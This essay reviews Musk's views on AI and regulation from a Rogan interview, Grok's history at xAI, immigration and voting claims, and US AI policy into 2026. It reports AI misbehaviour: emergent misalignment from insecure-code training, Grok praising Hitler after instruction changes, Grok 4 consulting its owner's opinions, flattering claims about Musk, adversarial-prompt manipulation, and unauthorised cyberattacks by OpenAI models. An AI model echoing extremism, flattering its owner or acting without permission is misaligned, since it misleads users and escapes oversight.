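Alexander was less worried about the Waluigi effect, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and got an anti-Nazi chatbot. Later evidence gives Musk's worry more support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security holes, and it began expressing admiration for Nazis in unrelated conversations. But if training can reverse a model's good aims, it can also reverse its curiosity.

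### Grok's record

In the months after the interview, Grok often gave unflattering answers about Musk, its owner. Ten days after the episode's release, *Elon Musk's AI turns on him* (Morris, 2024) reported that Grok had called him one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Grok described his political statements as inconsistent and his management style as erratic, but also credited him with positive contributions.

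In February 2025 users discovered Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and the company removed the line. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and the company started publishing its prompts.

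In June, Musk accused Grok of parroting the legacy media when it answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He called the answer false, but it was correct according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk then proposed that Grok rewrite all human knowledge and that xAI train the next version on the result. xAI would then be deciding what is true, so the rewrite might remove errors, but it would also remove true claims that the company mistook for errors.

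In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler and other antisemitic remarks on X. When users objected, its replies included "truth ain't always comfy". xAI apologised and blamed an update rather than the underlying language model. It said the update had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including ones to tell it like it is and not to fear offending the politically correct, and that these had led Grok to echo extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. On Rogan's show, repeated demands for vulgarity had barely changed how Grok talked, but eight months later a few lines of instructions changed it greatly, in a way xAI says it didn't intend. Grok sounded like a fearless truth-teller but was no more accurate than before.

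xAI released Grok 4 the day after those posts. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its opinion on abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it searched for what Musk had said. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew which company had made it, and looked up the views of xAI or Musk so as to match them. The explanation is plausible, and nobody need have planned it, but the effect was that Grok settled disputed questions by consulting its owner. xAI changed the instructions again. A later version, which Khetan and Khetan quote, allows Grok to override a user who tries to force a partisan answer and to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Taken literally, this would let it turn down Rogan's fourth request, although the request was legal. That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and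 Musk said people had manipulated it with adversarial prompts.

In January 2026, after X users had used Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women and in some cases children, Musk returned to the rule he had given Rogan. He said Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of any given country or state and that it would refuse to make anything illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, British and EU regulators opened investigations, and X restricted the editing of pictures of real people. Truth-seeking is little help with such requests. For Grok to refuse them where the law does not yet prohibit them, someone at xAI has to decide what counts as harming people and build that into the model.

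## Regulation and the case for Trump

A legislature or a regulator could make that decision instead of xAI. For years Musk has been asking governments to regulate AI, but with Rogan he mostly complained about regulators.

### Gulliver's strings

Musk thinks regulations grow every year until "everything is illegal", because agencies expand the simple tasks Congress gives them. The damage comes from the accumulation rather than from any single rule, like Gulliver "being tied down by a million little strings", in Musk Wiki's wording. He says war used to clear rules away, because a country that might lose drops whatever slows it down, but the United States hasn't faced that kind of threat for a long time.

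The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He thought stable countries accumulate lobbies and the rules that protect them, and that Germany and Japan grew quickly after 1945 partly because defeat had got rid of theirs. But the United States, which won the war, imposed rationing and price controls during it and came out with a much larger government than it had in the 1930s.

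Musk also told Rogan that the paperwork for a project grows roughly with the square of the number of agencies involved, because they have to meet each other, so five agencies make 25 combinations. Squaring counts every pair twice and also pairs each agency with itself. Ten agencies form 45 pairs, not 100, and 20 form 190, not 400, but he is right that doubling the agencies roughly quadruples the meetings. The formula assumes that every agency deals with every other. If one takes the lead and the rest report to it, 20 agencies need only 19 links, so better coordination might help as much as abolishing agencies.

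Musk's examples come from SpaceX. He said its giant rocket, Starship, sat on the pad for two months because the company could build a rocket faster than the government could process the paperwork. Rogan asked whether officials were doing this on purpose, and Musk said maybe a little. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, had given a different reason in September 2024, saying that SpaceX's changes to the rocket's configuration and flight plan required a deeper review. It issued the licence in October, and SpaceX flew Starship the next day.

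Musk's other example of over-regulation is a 2023 lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused SpaceX of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and refusing to hire them. Musk told Rogan that SpaceX would break the law either way, since one law forbids it to hire anyone who isn't a permanent resident, because rockets count as weapons technology, and another forbids it to discriminate against asylum seekers. But the two laws don't conflict. The weapons rules treat refugees and people who have already received asylum like permanent residents, and the suit concerned them, not people still waiting for a decision. The department moved to drop the case in February 2025, a month after Trump took office.

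Musk does want some regulators. He compares them to referees, saying that a football game needs some but shouldn't have more referees than players. He would cut agencies back to what Congress authorised, perhaps give departing staff two years' pay, and restore anything that turned out to be useful ("we'll put it right back"). This fits the Gulliver comparison. If every string looks harmless, reviewing them one at a time won't free anyone, so it makes sense to cut them in bulk and retie the few that mattered.

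### AI as an exception

Rogan raises automation less than ten minutes after the discussion of agencies, but in Speak's transcript neither man suggests that a law could affect how automation turns out.

Musk had argued elsewhere for regulating AI. He told a meeting of US state governors in 2017 that regulators usually act only after something has gone wrong, and that with AI this would be too late. The open letter he signed in 2023 called for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. That September, after a closed meeting of technology executives and senators, he said AI needed a referee.

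His most concrete commitment came ten weeks before the episode. In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, which he called a tough call that would upset some people. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, a size that probably no company had yet reached. Their developers would have had to:

- publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely
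- take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage
- hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours
- protect employees who reported dangers

The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The same day, he signed a bill about voter identification that Musk did complain about to Rogan.

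The two positions are compatible if AI is an exception, and there is a good argument that it is. Musk's plan for cutting rules relies on trial and error, which works only if people can recover from the errors. He tried it between January and May 2025, when he led the cost-cutting effort known as the Department of Government Efficiency. In February he told Trump's cabinet that his team had accidentally cancelled Ebola prevention and had restored it immediately. Officials disputed that it had been fully restored, but someone had noticed the mistake while there was still time to correct it. If a company loses control of an AI system more capable than its makers, there may be nobody able to correct the mistake.

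Musk makes a similar exception for viruses on the show. He condemns research that makes viruses more dangerous, says that scientists should develop the cure before the disease, and credits Barack Obama with stopping the funding in 2014. He thus approves of a restriction that the government imposed before any disaster (and lifted in 2017, during Trump's first term). An outbreak is also hard to reverse, so he seems to be applying the same principle, though he never states it.

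But Musk doesn't name any agency he would trust to regulate AI. He tells Rogan that agencies grow like tumours and that the government picks its enemies first and finds the crime afterwards. An AI regulator would presumably do the same, and its power to stop a training run could easily be used against xAI. It would also mean more meetings. By Musk's formula, adding a sixth agency to a project with five raises the number of combinations from 25 to 36.

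SB 1047 avoided part of this problem. It would have applied to a handful of very rich companies, and it relied mainly on their own safety plans, outside auditors and the courts. Someone who distrusts agencies could prefer a law of that kind without contradicting themselves. Musk may have had this in mind when he endorsed the bill, but he only compared AI to other products that could endanger the public.

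### "The last election"

Musk told Rogan that he had never been politically active before and that Trump had to win or America would lose its democracy. His two main arguments were about free speech and immigration.

Musk says free speech comes before democracy because people who hear only propaganda can't cast an informed vote. That was why he bought Twitter for $44 billion, a price he tells Rogan was far too high. He had grown uneasy about changes to the platform and thought its ban on Trump was insane. He expected a Harris administration to destroy X with lawsuits over hate speech and misinformation.

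Voters do need to be able to hear criticism of the people in power. But Musk's account of the purchase omits that he tried to abandon the deal in July 2022 and completed it that October, after Twitter had sued him. X has also given way to governments under his ownership. It restricted some posts in Turkey just before the presidential election of May 2023, which Musk defended as better than losing the whole service there. Harris had asked Twitter to suspend Trump's account in 2019, which gave Musk some reason to distrust her, but shutting down a platform is a much bigger step, and the courts would probably have stopped it.

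Musk's immigration argument concerned the six or seven swing states that decide presidential elections, often by 10,000 or 20,000 votes. He said the Democrats were flying huge numbers of illegal immigrants into those states, with increases of up to 700%, and would make them citizens as quickly as possible. He predicted that they would vote Democratic out of gratitude for benefits and in the hope of bringing in their families. The swing states would then be safe for the Democrats, as California is, and he said 2024 would have been the last real election. Rogan asked whether anybody had made a rational argument against this. Musk replied that the left avoided the subject because the claim was true, and invited people to show him where he was wrong.

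Musk is wrong about how soon the newcomers could vote. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, and most immigrants must hold a green card (permanent residence) for five years before they can apply for citizenship, or three if they are married to a citizen. People who receive asylum wait about five years in all, or longer if the authorities are slow. People without legal status mostly can't apply at all unless Congress changes the law, which in practice takes 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Musk correctly recalls that Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, wanted citizenship for all of the roughly 11 million people in the country illegally. But most of them had arrived years before Joe Biden became president, and under the plan Biden proposed in 2021, most would have waited eight years for citizenship.

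The flights were real, but they weren't aimed at swing states. Under one programme, about half a million people from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela flew in legally after finding American sponsors, and most landed in Florida, which Trump had already won twice. Musk's percentages mean little without the starting numbers, since a rise from 1,000 people to 8,000 is a 700% increase.

How immigrants vote matters more. Musk imagines 200,000 of them in a state decided by 20,000 votes. Pew Research Center surveys found that naturalised citizens preferred Biden to Trump by 59% to 38% in 2020. If all 200,000 became citizens and half voted, that split would give the Democrats a net gain of 21,000 votes, just enough to flip the state. In 2024 naturalised citizens preferred Harris by 51% to 47%, which would give the Democrats a net gain of only 4,000. The party would be taking a large political risk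 for voters who might well stop supporting it.

California is weaker evidence than it looks. Rogan says, and Musk agrees, that the amnesty Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 turned the state Democratic. But Bill Clinton won California in 1992, when hardly anyone could yet have become a citizen through that amnesty, so something else must have started the change. The argument has some basis, because immigrants and their children did help keep the state Democratic later.

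Musk also says California had made it illegal to show identification when voting, and that the only reason was to cheat. The law forbids local governments from demanding identification at the polls unless state or federal law requires it. The legislature passed it after the city of Huntington Beach adopted its own requirement, and it didn't take effect until January 2025. Voters can still show a driving licence, though an official may well tell them to put it away. Most democracies do ask for identification, as Musk says, and Californians could reasonably want the same. But non-citizens rarely get onto the rolls. Georgia, a swing state, checked its 8.2 million registered voters in 2024 and found 20 non-citizens.

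Trump won all seven swing states the next day. He carried Arizona by about 187,000 votes, four years after losing it by about 10,000. States that the Democrats had supposedly been stacking in their own favor for years moved toward Trump, though this doesn't refute a prediction about what would have happened had he lost.

In explaining his support for Trump, Musk talks about liberty, merit, secure borders, safe streets, government spending and the euthanized squirrel Peanut, but not AI policy. The Republican platform had promised in July to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, the main federal safety measure at the time. Musk was therefore backing both a state AI safety law and a candidate who planned to repeal the federal order.

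### AI policy under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. It had required companies to tell the government when they trained the largest models and to share the results of their safety tests. Three days later, Trump ordered his staff to draw up a plan for removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

Musk's ideas had more influence on the order against "woke AI" that Trump signed in July 2025. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and truth-seeking, which means that they answer factual questions accurately and admit when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. One of its examples of bad behaviour is the misgendering answer that Musk had described to Rogan. The order applies only to government purchases, and it treats truthfulness as a matter of quality. Musk had proposed truth-seeking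 as a way to keep a superintelligence from killing people, a danger the order doesn't address.

The administration's allies also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill with a clause blocking most state AI laws for ten years. In June Rogan, who had endorsed Trump, spent about 12 minutes of his show on AI safety and was appalled by the clause. Musk, who had just left the government, was also attacking the bill, which he called a "disgusting abomination", but his objection was that it would add to the national debt. The quarrel suspended his alliance with Trump for several months. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, and in December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

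xAI has been selective about rules for itself. In July 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies but rejected the rest, calling parts of it harmful to innovation. It released Grok 4 that month without the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish, and produced one about six weeks later. In December it sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that this would expose trade secrets and force the company to speak. A company can object to disclosing its data and still favour safety rules, so the lawsuit doesn't contradict Musk's support for SB 1047. The late report is harder to excuse, because that bill would have made companies publish their safety plans.

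### "Dario is right"

In August 2026 Musk was still arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, for a reason that Landymore could make no sense of in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026). Less than three weeks later he backed a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay saying that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He feared that self-improving AI systems could advance faster than companies' ability to control them, and he pointed to cyberattacks that OpenAI's models had carried out without permission, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Musk's full reply was "Dario is right", which Brewster quotes in the article of that title (2026). By the end of the day the four biggest laboratories had endorsed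 a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). His adviser David Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" and left safety to the developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that there were still no new laws two months later.

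A slowdown would suit Musk commercially, since xAI is behind and could use the time to catch up. People suspected him of this motive in 2023, when he signed the pause letter in the same month he registered xAI. His support for SB 1047 counts against that suspicion, because the bill would have bound xAI too. So does his long record of warnings about AI, which began before he had an AI company to protect.

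It's also unclear what Musk agreed to. On 30 November Amodei listed the laws he wanted: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one, and government power to block training or release. VandeHei and Allen list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the companies whose leaders called for limits or regulation that week, but not xAI. Sacks objected that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules while start-ups can't, an objection that would fit with what Musk said on Rogan's show. If Musk still thinks Amodei is right, he would have to let the government put evaluators inside xAI and stop its training runs, which is more power than the launch regulators he complained about have over SpaceX's software.
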